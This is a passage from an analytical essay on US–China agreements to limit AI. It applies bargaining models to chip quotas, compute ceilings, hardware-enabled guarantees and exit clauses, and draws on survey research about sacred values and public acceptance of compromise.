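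Recent events support their claim that the two kinds of use are hard to separate. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on the outputs of commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An inspector who examined the original models would have seen ordinary commercial products.

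The argument is strongest when the alternative is a rule about purpose, such as a ban on military AI. A ceiling on training operations applies to a weapons laboratory and a translation company alike, so inspectors need not tell them apart. The shared data centre would reduce the exposure further, if it worked. But a state must also show that it has no undeclared chips, and its rival will want to look for them inside military bases. Barnett considers refusal of such inspections a major obstacle, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of nuclear sites under the START treaties. Harack and colleagues recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, which would help more with new sites than with existing ones.

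Vaynman and Volpe propose making military systems that use AI easier to recognise, instead of limiting AI itself. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" with common standards. Military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special hardware or use isolated networks. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the standards to obtain advanced military AI, much as buyers of civilian nuclear technology have to accept safeguards.

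Their precedent is the long-range rocket. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the launchers stayed above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Armies wanted silos because they protected the missiles. A watermark offers its owner no such protection, and a state that wanted to hide a weapon could leave the watermark out. Isolated networks are more like the silos, since a military has its own reasons to keep its systems off the internet.

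The cartel would not settle how much AI each state may have. It might let states count AI-enabled weapons instead of the computing power behind them, but a rival could then focus on weapons the agreement did not cover.

### Rough units and frequent revision

Advocates of metering can reply that a unit only has to stay accurate enough until the next revision. On Tadepalli's range, a chip could be worth 3.5 to about 430 times its original value after three years, but only 1.5 to 7.5 times after one. If the parties reset the ceiling each year based on what new models could do, their errors would not have time to compound.

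The rules for revising the ceiling would then matter as much as its level. With the vetoes in MIRI's draft, either power could block a reduction, and an unchanged ceiling would permit more capable models each year. A ceiling that fell on a fixed schedule unless both states voted to stop the reductions would be safer in this respect, but it would be harder to get states to sign.

Past progress may also exaggerate how fast a cap would erode. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the improvements it tested gave a combined gain of only 7.9 times for models at about 10^15 FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the field over a decade. Most of the gain came from a few changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if developers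 have the compute to exploit them. In that case, if compute stops growing, capability eventually does too.

This defence is reasonable but not secure. Epoch AI notes that the experiments behind it stopped at 10^18 FLOP and that the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. Capabilities have also risen recently without much growth in training compute, perhaps because of better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* acknowledges that developers who could no longer run larger experiments would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well in small ones.

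The supply of chips is a stronger argument for metering. Chip-making has choke points, on which Belfield's proposal relies, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett points out. New chips are easier to track than those already sold. Vaynman and Volpe, however, say AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialised factories, and they cite DeepSeek's success under American export controls. That success shows that capability can spread despite a choke point in chips, which is a reason to doubt the exchange rate between chips and capability, but it doesn't make chips harder to count.

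Even an accurate count would not keep an agreement stable if the total kept growing. In Gan's model, two countries pause development of better AI but keep adding compute. If the trailing country cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch the leader. After two years, it would need less than six because it would have more chips. Deterring it would require more and more monitoring, and in Gan's example the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. Capping the number of chips would remove the cause of this problem, but capping only training runs would not.

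### Which units suit a cap or a division

| Unit | For a common cap | For a division between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Suitable, if the parties keep lowering the limit | Unsuitable, because it leaves out use |
| Chips | Suitable, especially alongside a training limit | The best available, but only roughly fair |
| Electric power | Useful for checking declared chips | Too crude, because newer chips do more with the same power |
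| Tokens | Unsuitable, because weak and strong models count alike | Suitable only for access that the supplier can cut off |
| Test scores | Useful for deciding when to change other limits | Unsuitable |
| Copies of a model | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |

A cap can work with a wide margin for error, as long as everyone stays below the level they fear, but a division has to preserve a ratio, which can be upset by a small difference in methods, or by access to a rival's models. The leading state would know that some of what it built with a larger quota would reach its rival anyway. It would probably ask for limits on distillation and published weights as well as chips, though distillation and published weights are much harder to count.

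## Whether a share of AI can be held without shifting power

A division of chips that both states accept when they sign may fail later if the chips make one of them stronger. A stake is power-shifting if holding it strengthens a state in the next round of bargaining. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. A state that gives up high ground also loses some of its ability to defend the rest of its land. The 60-40 split held without an outside guarantor only because neither share changed the odds of a later war. Shares of AI may change those odds, because a government can use its chips to design weapons, break into a rival's computers or build better AI.

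### Small concessions and sudden jumps

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, tested the intuition that states will never concede anything that strengthens a rival, since the rival will come back for more. In the model, two states divide territory over many rounds. In each round, state A announces a division, and state B either accepts it or goes to war. The territory each state held in the previous round determines its chance of winning.

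Fearon proved that the two sides never fight if the territory can be finely divided, the odds of winning a war change smoothly with how much each side holds, and leaders do not enjoy gambling. A takes a piece just small enough that B would rather lose it than fight, and in the next round A takes another.

Suppose that a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, that a war would cost B as much as the whole territory yields in one round, and that each round counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. A then takes 1 per cent of the territory per round, so if the two start with half each, B has none left after 50 rounds. If territory did not affect power, A would take 10 per cent at once and then stop. When it does, B's worry about the future makes each concession smaller, but the concessions continue until B has no territory.

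Territorial concessions between two states end in a roughly equal division if extra territory adds less than proportionally to a state's strength. The state giving ground loses power more slowly than it loses land, so it becomes more willing to resist. If extra territory adds more than proportionally, a state that starts well ahead absorbs all or nearly all of the other. For AI, the corresponding question is whether a country with twice the chips gains less than twice the strength, or whether an early lead leads to a larger one.

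The peaceful result fails when a small transfer can sharply change the odds of winning a war. Fearon imagines a river halfway between two capitals. Each state can defend its own bank, but an army that gets across can conquer everything. If A has grown strong enough to prefer war to the river border, B must offer it something to avoid war, but any land on B's side would let A conquer the rest. Both would gain if A could commit to stopping after a small advance, but once across, A would have no reason to keep that promise.

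Indivisible units also make power shift in jumps, however small the units are. Giving up one unit permanently changes the odds of winning a war, whereas in Fearon's model a state bears the losses of a war only once. A state that cares enough about the future will therefore refuse to give up even one unit. The earlier rule, that a unit no larger than the bargaining range guarantees a deal, does not always hold. In the example above, B would refuse to give up any unit larger than 1 per cent of the territory. If B valued each round only 1 per cent less than the one before, it would refuse to give up any unit larger than a ten-thousandth of the territory. A single chip from a stock of a million would be small enough in both cases.

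A refusal leads to war only if the other state would rather fight than live with the existing division. In Fearon's model, this happens when power is moderately uneven, while states that are roughly equal or very unequal stay at peace.

### How large a shift is too large

Suppose two states, A and B, each value the present at 1 and the future at 9. Fighting costs each side 1, each has an even chance of winning today, and the winner takes both the present and the future. If B fights now, it can expect half of 10, minus 1, which is 4.

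But A is growing and would win a later war with probability 0.9. A could then expect 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1 from fighting, so it would accept no less in a later deal. That leaves B at most 1.9 of the future. Even if A lets B have all of the present, B gets at most 2.9 by waiting. B therefore fights now, even though both sides know everything relevant about each other and could divide the stake in any proportion.

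A loses from this too, since war now is worth only 4 to it. A would promise B half of the 10, but B knows that A could take most of that half back once A was stronger.

Suppose a quota on chips limits A's later chance of winning to 0.6. A could then expect only 4.4 from a later war, which leaves up to 4.6 of the future for B. Waiting gives B up to 5.6, so it no longer has to fight. The quota helps by slowing the shift in power, and it would help just as much if the stake had always been easy to divide.

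Powell gives the general condition. Let M stand for what a state can secure by fighting and V for everything there is to divide, with later gains already discounted to today's value. Bargaining breaks down if

M_A(later) − M_A(now) > V − [M_A(now) + M_B(now)].

The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is the surplus that the two states save by not fighting. In the example, the surplus is 10 − (4 + 4) = 2. Without a quota, A's position improves from 4 to 7.1, a shift of 3.1, which exceeds the surplus. With the quota, it improves only to 4.4. Any quota that keeps A's later chance below about 0.78 leaves some deal that B would prefer to war.

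Whether B gets such a deal depends on the later bargaining. If A drives the hardest bargain it can, B gets only what it could expect from a later war. When A's chance of winning that war is 0.6, this is 0.4 × 9 − 1 = 2.6. Adding what B gets in the present brings the total to 3.6, still less than the 4 it could expect from fighting at once. Waiting is safe for B regardless of how the later talks go only if the quota keeps A's chance of winning at or below five in nine. Peace is therefore possible under a quota that lets the odds shift by ten points, but much more likely if the shift is limited to five.

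A rising state, A, has a reason to accept a quota on its own growth. The alternative is a war worth 4 to A, whereas under the quota A and its rival, B, have 10 to share. But if A can break the quota as soon as it is strong enough, B faces the same threat as it would without one.

The value of the future also matters. If it is worth 99 instead of 9 and fighting still takes 1 from each side, the highest later chance of winning that leaves room for a deal falls from 0.78 to about 0.53. Powell thinks it more natural to assume that fighting destroys a fraction of whatever is at stake, which makes peace easier to sustain. If that fraction is d, patient states can tolerate a shift of up to d/(1 − d) in the chance of winning, however much the future is worth. For a war that would destroy a fifth of the stake, that is 25 percentage points.

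If a race would waste only a fiftieth, as in the earlier example of profitable data centres, an agreement can tolerate a shift in power of just two percentage points. This assumes that each state could secure its expected share by racing at once. Governments that expect to lose little from racing would therefore need the most exact quotas in their agreements.

### Whether AI's worth rises in steps

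Many strategists expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others indefinitely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) list the means people have in mind: new kinds of weapon, devastating cyberattacks and highly effective foreign influence campaigns. Some expect such a lead to defeat even nuclear deterrence. If they are right, the last chip or improvement before that point would shift power, as the far bank does in Fearon's river example.

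People usually expect a step because AI can help build its successors, so a small lead may grow into a large one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that states that fell behind might find it practically impossible to catch up while this growth lasted. Rivals might then attack early to avoid being left behind. Katzke and Futerman (2025), whom Patell and Guest cite on this danger, favour avoiding it by not developing superintelligence at all. A government that thinks the prize is worth racing for should expect its rivals to see an equally large threat.

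Self-reinforcing growth can have the same effect on bargaining as a jump, even though it is continuous. Suppose one country's AI has a capability of 100 and is growing at 10 per cent a month, while its rival's has 90 and is growing at 9 per cent. If each growth rate rises in proportion to capability, the leader has 1,000 after nine months and the follower about 470. Less than a month later, the leader has 10,000 and the follower about 830. If negotiators met once a year, the two countries would go from near equality to a gap of twelve to one between meetings. This matters because Powell's condition depends on how far power moves before the parties can bargain again.

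A self-reinforcing lead should have widened the gap between American and Chinese models, but in late 2026 Chinese models were still about seven months behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) assumes that the gap will stay that size. But Chinese developers also learn from American models, so the gap could stay steady even if research were speeding up on both sides.

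Direct measurements of research progress do not settle the question either. Tadepalli's central estimate is that a chip does 2.5 times as much useful work each year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. If AI assistance doubled that pace, the yearly increase would be 2.5 × 2.5, or about 6.3 times, which is still within the range. Patell and Guest note that AI already helps to develop AI, but these figures are too uncertain to show whether it helps enough to make a lead self-reinforcing.

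### What nuclear weapons would still deter

Fearon returned to the subject in a 2025 chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. He argues that AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence, even if it far exceeds human abilities. A state could escape deterrence only by destroying its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stopping practically all of them from reaching their targets.

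A surprise attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender could add decoys. Suppose a state keeps 200 warheads in separate places and AI gives an attacker a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the attacker has only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, it would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent on each warhead.

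A perfect defence looks no easier. Missiles can change course at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict, and a state facing a good missile shield could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities or leave them on the seabed. Fearon seems to doubt that AI could also detect every smuggled bomb.

North Korea's population is 7 per cent of America's and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Before 1945, a state's safety depended on the relative size of its army and economy, so a rival's sudden growth could threaten its survival. According to Fearon's chapter, even enormous growth driven by AI would not let one nuclear state conquer another. Similarly, in the 1996 model, if nuclear weapons favour defence, as Fearon noted many scholars believed, a change in resources has less effect on the odds of winning a war, and unequal shares become easier to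 accept.

This is a strong argument against there being a threshold beyond which either the United States or China could conquer the other. It is a weaker argument against shifts in power over smaller matters. According to the chapter, AI could still help a state take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, or territory that a nuclear opponent does not consider vital. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

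Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger party tends to win. He compares conflicts between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so caring more about the outcome matters at least as much as strength. Even so, the protection nuclear weapons give against invasion does little to reassure a government that wants AI for economic growth or influence abroad.

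The defence also takes time. States can hide more submarines or disconnect their command systems from outside networks, but only if they see the danger early enough. Fearon expects change in the physical world to be slow enough to give them some time, because many people must make many decisions before factories and armies can use a new idea. The countermeasures could also create new dangers, such as another nuclear arms race.

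### When leaders believe in a threshold

A threshold that does not exist can still cause a war if leaders believe in it. Karl Mueller argues in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how fast anyone approaches it or what its actual effects would be. In a footnote to the 1996 paper, Fearon credits the political scientist Harrison Wagner with a similar idea, that people may not think in smoothly changing probabilities. They may feel that they have a chance with what they hold now but would surely lose if they conceded any more.

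In the earlier example, suppose B thinks that A's later chance of winning will be 0.9 if a threshold exists and will stay at 0.5 if it doesn't. At best, waiting gives B 2.9 in the first case and 6.5 in the second, compared with 4 from fighting now. B therefore fights if it puts the probability of a threshold above 69 per cent. If it expects A to drive the hardest possible bargain later, waiting gives it only 1 or 4.5, and it fights if it puts the probability above 14 per cent. B may therefore fight even if it thinks a threshold is unlikely, because it expects A to use any decisive advantage to bargain hard.

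The right remedy depends on whether the threshold is real. If it is imaginary, better information removes the reason to fight. Kreps argues along these lines in the same collection that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, and that faster and more transparent development could shorten it. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies in effect that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

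If the threshold is real, clearer information makes a fight more likely. In the example, B might have waited for a good offer when it was 50 per cent sure, but it will fight if it is certain. Accurate counts of chips would reassure a government only if it also believed that its rival could not cross the threshold with any feasible number of chips or any better way of using them.

Mueller adds that China might not attack even then, because its leaders may be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy the technology and put it to better use.

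### Limits built into the chips

A quota can hold power steady only if neither state gains much by breaking it first. Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another shift in power, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, and attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points while being attacked lowers it by as much, then under any division at least one state would do better by attacking. Secretly breaking a limit on AI could give a state the same kind of advantage.

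Aarne and Petrie propose reducing this advantage with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant casing with a second processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done or block forbidden work. Rivals could design the device together, or each could supply one of two processors that would both have to authorize any work before it ran. The proposal includes several ways to preserve a balance of power.

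| Arrangement | What it leaves unsettled | Is the new hardware necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit model size, training data or training operations | Methods improve, and a state with more chips can put them into research | It makes checking and enforcement possible |
| Limit all data-centre computing power | One state may use its chips better | No, tracking chips from the factory would do |
| Limit test results | Developers may cheat, and a state with more chips can run more copies | It makes checking and enforcement possible |
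| Share the leading models | Someone must make the leader share | It can keep the recipient from extracting the weights |
| Let each side switch off much of the other's computing | A state may use the threat to extract other concessions | Yes |

Sharing would deal with power more directly than any quota on chips, but the leader would have to give up its lead. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer a narrower promise not to build anything that threatens others' survival, such as a shield against nuclear missiles. A follower has reason to refuse that promise, because by the time somebody invents an unforeseen weapon, it may be too far behind to bargain. It would do better to insist on a balance while it still has leverage. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed follower has less reason to worry.

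To see whether such agreements would last, Aarne and Petrie give a value of 1 to an agreement that both sides keep. If one side breaks it, a race follows. Winning the race is worth 1.5, losing is worth nothing, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If the side that defects first wins with probability P, its expected value is 1.5 × 0.9 × P. That exceeds 1 only when P is above about 0.74, so a state would need odds of almost three to one to expect to gain by cheating. Inspectors who caught cheating quickly would keep P closer to one half.

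The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If winning is worth 2, the limit on P falls to 0.56, though a one-in-three chance of catastrophe would bring it back up to 0.75. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe, and if losing is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the limit in the original case drops to 0.68. Valuing cooperation at 1 also assumes that the agreement preserves the existing balance. If better methods let one side pull ahead under the quota, so that the agreement is worth only 0.8 to the other side, the other side would cheat at any P above 0.59.

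The same arithmetic applies to joining. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from the race, so it would stay out. The follower could bring it in with a concession worth a little more than 0.08. The leader would join without a concession if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent.

How the hardware enforces the limits also matters. If chips only report how they were used, a state can leave the agreement overnight, but its rival can leave just as fast, so neither gains much of a lead. Chips that block forbidden work could be set to accept new rules only when every major state has signed them, which would prevent a sudden exit. But a state that secretly found a flaw could unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked. In Powell's terms, this system prevents many small shifts in power but risks one very large one. Aarne and Petrie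 think the reporting system would probably be more stable.

### Promises not to use an advantage

A leading state could instead keep its lead and promise not to abuse it. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could, a policy they call restraint. They treat preserving a balance of AI capabilities as a separate strategy.

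The promise has to hold after the shift in power that makes it necessary. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 from exploiting a decisive advantage, while a restrained one would gain nothing. A rival learns little from a gesture that requires either government to give up 10, since the aggressive one would give up 10 now to avoid an attack and collect 100 later. A deposit that the government would forfeit by breaking its word is better in principle, but it would have to be worth more than 100. Public promises have a similar weakness, because voters may not punish a leader for betraying a foreign adversary, and a dominant state may not care what other governments think.

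Intentions can also change. The officials who make the promise may leave office, or overwhelming power may change what they want. Rivals therefore have to judge both the present government and whoever will be in charge when the advantage arrives.

The United States could try to remove the choice by building AI systems that are unable or unwilling to help with such an attack. Patell and Guest see several obstacles. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse particular requests reliably, and rivals would need proof that the United States had no secret systems without the restriction. A system that refused to design a weapon might still help build a successor that would design one, or contribute to ordinary science with military uses. Hardware limits such as flexHEGs might help, but they could take several more years to develop.

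Restraint looks more promising if the rival is unsure what it faces. A rival will fear destruction only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one and that the United States would use it. If it gives each of these an even chance, independently of the others, the combined probability is 12.5 per cent. This is just below the 14 per cent at which B, in the earlier example, would fight even when it expected the hardest later bargain. Modest measures could matter in such a case, including regular diplomacy and written instructions that tell AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. However, a government that plans for the worst case will not multiply the three probabilities, and if a government does multiply them, a single hostile speech may raise its estimate above 14 per cent.

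A quota has an advantage over all these promises because it takes effect while both sides can still retaliate, whereas a promise of restraint has to hold after one side has lost that ability.

### What happens when the limits end

When a quota expires, the shift in power it held off can return. Suppose a quota has kept A's chance of winning a war at 0.6 and is about to expire, with the present worth 1 and the future worth 9. If A's chance will then rise to 0.9, B gets at most 2.9 by waiting and 3 by fighting, so B again has a reason to fight just before the quota ends. If the quota is instead relaxed in stages, and the first stage would raise A's chance only to 0.7, B could get up to 4.7 by waiting. Further increases would reduce that figure, but several small shifts can avoid the war that one large shift would cause.

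Finke envisions a gradual exit of this kind, in which the parties raise a ceiling on training computation each time they meet a condition. Existing treaties offer little guidance, because none of those Finke surveyed, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, contains criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly deal with members that want to leave early.

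Finke judges possible conditions first by how accurately they track the danger, then by how much freedom they leave governments, how easily everyone can verify them and whether they have worked before. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. Progress in safety research would be a better guide, though governments may disagree about how much is enough. Companies with money at stake would also work hard to satisfy the wording of any condition, regardless of its purpose.

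Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the ceiling. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw earlier with four months' notice. Four months is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct. Finke chose this period so that, if a country outside the agreement began to catch up, members would have time to respond before it drew level.

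A short notice period protects members against outsiders but makes them somewhat less safe from one another. A state that has prepared in secret can use its chips at full strength after four months, when its rival may have only just begun to adjust. The risk is greater if the agreement limits only training runs and both sides have kept buying chips, as in Gan's model.

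## Whether governments and publics would accept a share

A quota that leaves the balance of power unchanged can still fail if a government cannot defend it at home. In late 1999 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, was reportedly willing to withdraw from the Golan Heights for peace with Syria, but backed out because he had not prepared the public. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, use the episode to explain why negotiators need to know what ordinary people would accept. There is little evidence on what people would accept for AI, and most of it is indirect. The best studies of when people refuse to share concern disputed land and, in one case, nuclear technology.

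### An island with a past

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Belief in territorial indivisibility and public preferences for dispute resolution*, surveyed 2,621 Japanese adults online in September 2016. Everyone read about a dispute between Japan and a neighbouring country over an island. The researchers varied three details at random. The neighbour's military was strong or weak, the island had economic value or its value was unknown, and it had historically belonged to Japan, to the neighbour or to nobody. Respondents then said whether they could accept each of four outcomes:

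- joint sovereignty and joint use
- Japanese sovereignty with joint use
- Japanese sovereignty and sole use, with compensation for the neighbour
- Japanese sovereignty and sole use, without compensation

The researchers inferred from these answers how firmly each person believed the island was indivisible. They did not ask directly, because many people might have felt obliged to say it was.

When the island had once been Japan's, 25 per cent of those with an opinion accepted joint sovereignty and use, compared with 42 and 45 per cent in the other two versions. Past Japanese ownership also made people more likely to accept sole possession without compensation. Neither the island's economic value nor the neighbour's strength made a difference, although in Fearon's model a strong opponent is a good reason to settle for less.

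The researchers also told half of the respondents that the United Nations or the International Court of Justice would monitor the deal with compensation, but this made almost no difference to how many accepted it. Fang and colleagues conclude that respondents were not particularly concerned about enforcement. This was a weak test, though, because under that deal Japan would already have the whole island and would lose little if the neighbour broke its word. Monitoring might matter more to people whose country had to give something up first, such as a stock of working chips.

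Random assignment means that the island's past ownership caused these differences. Excluding 232 people who were unsure about every outcome, 381 of the remaining 2,389 (16 per cent) would accept only full possession without compensation. This group was larger when Japan had once owned the island, which is also an experimental result. The study's findings about policy, however, are only correlations. After adjustment for other differences between respondents, 77 per cent of this group supported limited military action and 57 per cent full military action, compared with 38 and 18 per cent of everyone else. The belief that the island was indivisible may have led people to favour force, or a hawkish temperament may have produced both attitudes.

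Fang and Li ran a similar survey in China, published in 2020, and found the same effect of historical ownership. The two publics favoured different means.

| Policy | Japan, open to compromise | Japan, full possession only | China, open to compromise | China, full possession only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International arbitration | About 90% | 87% | 62% | 38% |
| Economic sanctions | 26% | 59% | 64% | 78% |

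Japan does not control the islands in two of its three disputes, so it could gain territory from a court ruling. China controls some of the islands it claims in the South China Sea and could lose them. The Japanese respondents probably also expected sanctions to cost Japan more than the Chinese respondents expected them to cost China. Even people who will accept only the whole island seem to weigh the drawbacks of each way to get it.

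More than half of the Japanese respondents (1,410) had a real country in mind. Those who thought only of China or only of South Korea were more likely to find sole possession acceptable than those who thought only of Russia. Japan and its rival both claim to be the historical owner in the disputes with China and South Korea, while only Japan does in the dispute with Russia. The subgroups are small (135 people thought only of South Korea) and were not randomly assigned, but the pattern suggests that opinion hardens more when both countries claim historical ownership than when only one does.

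None of the four outcomes divided the island by area, so the experiment shows what makes people unwilling to share, but not whether smaller pieces would have made them more willing.

### Money and recognition

Psychologists use the term "sacred value" for something, religious or not, that a person refuses to give up for any amount of money or material goods. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied how people with sacred values respond to offers, surveying 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Among the settlers, 46 per cent said that the Jewish people must never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. About four fifths of the refugees held the same view about their right to return to their former homes in Israel, and 54 per cent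 of the students held it about both the right of return and Jerusalem.

Each respondent judged hypothetical peace deals. A randomly chosen third read a deal that required a painful concession, another third read the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest read it with the other side making a concession on something it held sacred. Three of the six deals are given below.

| Respondents | What their side would give up | Material benefit | Symbolic concession by the other side |
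|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | The right of return | $1 billion a year from the United States and the European Union for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year from Israel to each Palestinian family for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

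People who opposed the concession but did not hold it sacred objected less when the deal included a benefit, as a bargaining theorist would expect. Adding a benefit made people who held it sacred angrier and more supportive of violence, while symbolic concessions reduced both reactions. Among settlers, the odds of strongly supporting a violent response fell by three quarters. The odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half among students, as did the odds among refugees of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack.

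These concessions would have changed almost nothing in practice. The settlers' deal already stated that Israel would take in no refugees, so a Palestinian promise to drop the claim did not affect where anyone would live. Respondents who read about such a gesture were no more confident that the two sides would carry out the deal peacefully, which suggests that its appeal did not come from making the other side look more trustworthy. They seem to have cared about the recognition for its own sake.

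The researchers could randomly assign offers but not beliefs. Offering money did make the absolutists angrier, but another trait they shared, such as distrust of foreign donors, might explain why they reacted differently from their neighbours. The deals were also all hypothetical. *What Sustains Wars*, a later work from the same line of research, warns that business-like negotiation would probably fail in conflicts of this kind, but its evidence is about the most committed fighters, not voters in general.

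The reasoning behind the 2007 study is its most worrying part for metering. Ginges and colleagues expected outrage to grow as the attempt to measure a sacred thing on a practical scale became more obvious. If they are right, a schedule of units could offend people even before anyone offered them money. But their experiments tested added benefits, and every version of the settlers' deal in the table gave the land as 99 per cent, so the effect of the number itself remains unknown.

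An interview they quote suggests that one person can be willing to count some parts of a dispute but not others. In June 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, said that the 1967 borders could be adjusted "on a dunam for dunam basis" (a dunam is a tenth of a hectare). But he wanted an apology for 1948 before negotiating over the right of return, and no amount of land could replace that apology.

A public can include absolutists and still be willing to accept many possible agreements. In the spring of 2022, Cavatorta and colleagues asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank possible peace agreements. The agreements covered eight issues, and each issue either stayed as it was or changed in a specified way, giving 256 combinations. One issue was Israel's share of the water, which would either stay at 71 per cent or fall to 60. Every respondent ranked eight agreements and then placed the status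 quo among them. The preferences estimated from these rankings imply that both peoples favoured 55 of the 256 combinations over the status quo.

That is a wide choice for such a bitter conflict. But the estimates are averages, so a deal can count as acceptable to Israelis even if a determined minority would fight it. The method also assumes that people will trade a loss on one issue for a gain on another, which absolutists refuse to do. The survey also predates the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, and exposure to violence was already making Israelis in the sample less willing to compromise.

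### Iran's nuclear programme

A nuclear programme is a closer match for computer chips than a holy city is, because nuclear technology is also recent and has both civilian and military uses. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians online in Farsi, asking 1,418 about nuclear energy and the other 579 about nuclear weapons. They classed respondents as holding the programme sacred if they said that Iran should not stop it "no matter how great the benefits are". This group made up 14 per cent of those asked about nuclear energy and 13 per cent of those asked about nuclear weapons.

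In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear programmes and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. A random third of respondents read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and another third read that it would face more sanctions if it refused. Most people's answers did not depend on which version they read. Among those who held nuclear energy sacred, both the money and the threat lowered approval and raised the anger they expected other Iranians to feel. Neither had these effects among those who held nuclear weapons sacred.

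The results do not quite show that Iranians would bargain over weapons but not over energy, which their government had long called an inalienable right. Only 75 people held the weapons programme sacred, so the study could easily have missed an effect among them, and a direct test found no statistically significant difference between the energy and weapons results. The sample was also far from typical of Iran, since 83 per cent were male, about three quarters had a degree, and over 40 per cent lived abroad. In the energy and weapons groups combined, 15 per cent of those living in Iran held the programme sacred, compared with 10 per cent of those abroad. Within Iran, the view was more common in rural provinces than in the large cities.

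Dehghani and colleagues stress that an issue can become sacred without a long history. Iranian leaders had presented the dispute as the latest in a series of foreign attempts to hold the country back, and one minister compared the sanctions to those imposed on the Prophet Muhammad by his enemies. Dehghani and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that sacred values tend to be insensitive to quantity. Someone who thinks it wrong to give up any part of something may object as strongly to losing a tenth as to losing half, and finer units would not reassure them.

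But a small minority does not always decide policy. In 2015 Iran's government accepted numerical limits on its uranium enrichment, although some Iranians must still have thought that no benefit could justify them.

### How Washington and Beijing describe their aims

The White House opened its July 2025 AI Action Plan by describing a race for dominance in AI. It wrote that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). President Trump has also said that the country must have the most powerful AI systems in the world, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

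Chinese leaders describe their goals differently. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should be self-reliant in AI, and the government's plan for global AI governance, published that July, lists respect for sovereignty among its principles. At a conference in July 2026, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes this speech and a 2025 warning by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang about "reckless competition among countries". MIRI chose these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a balanced sample of what Chinese officials say.

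Goddard's argument that public reasons limit which settlements a leader can accept applies directly to these aims.

| Stated aim | Can both countries achieve it? | What kind of agreement would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unchallenged dominance | No | One that preserves a clear American lead |
| Self-reliance | Yes | One that lets each country make its own chips |
| Respect for sovereignty | Yes | One with inspections that both accept as equals |
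| Human control of AI | Yes, and each may need the other's help | A common ceiling on dangerous systems |

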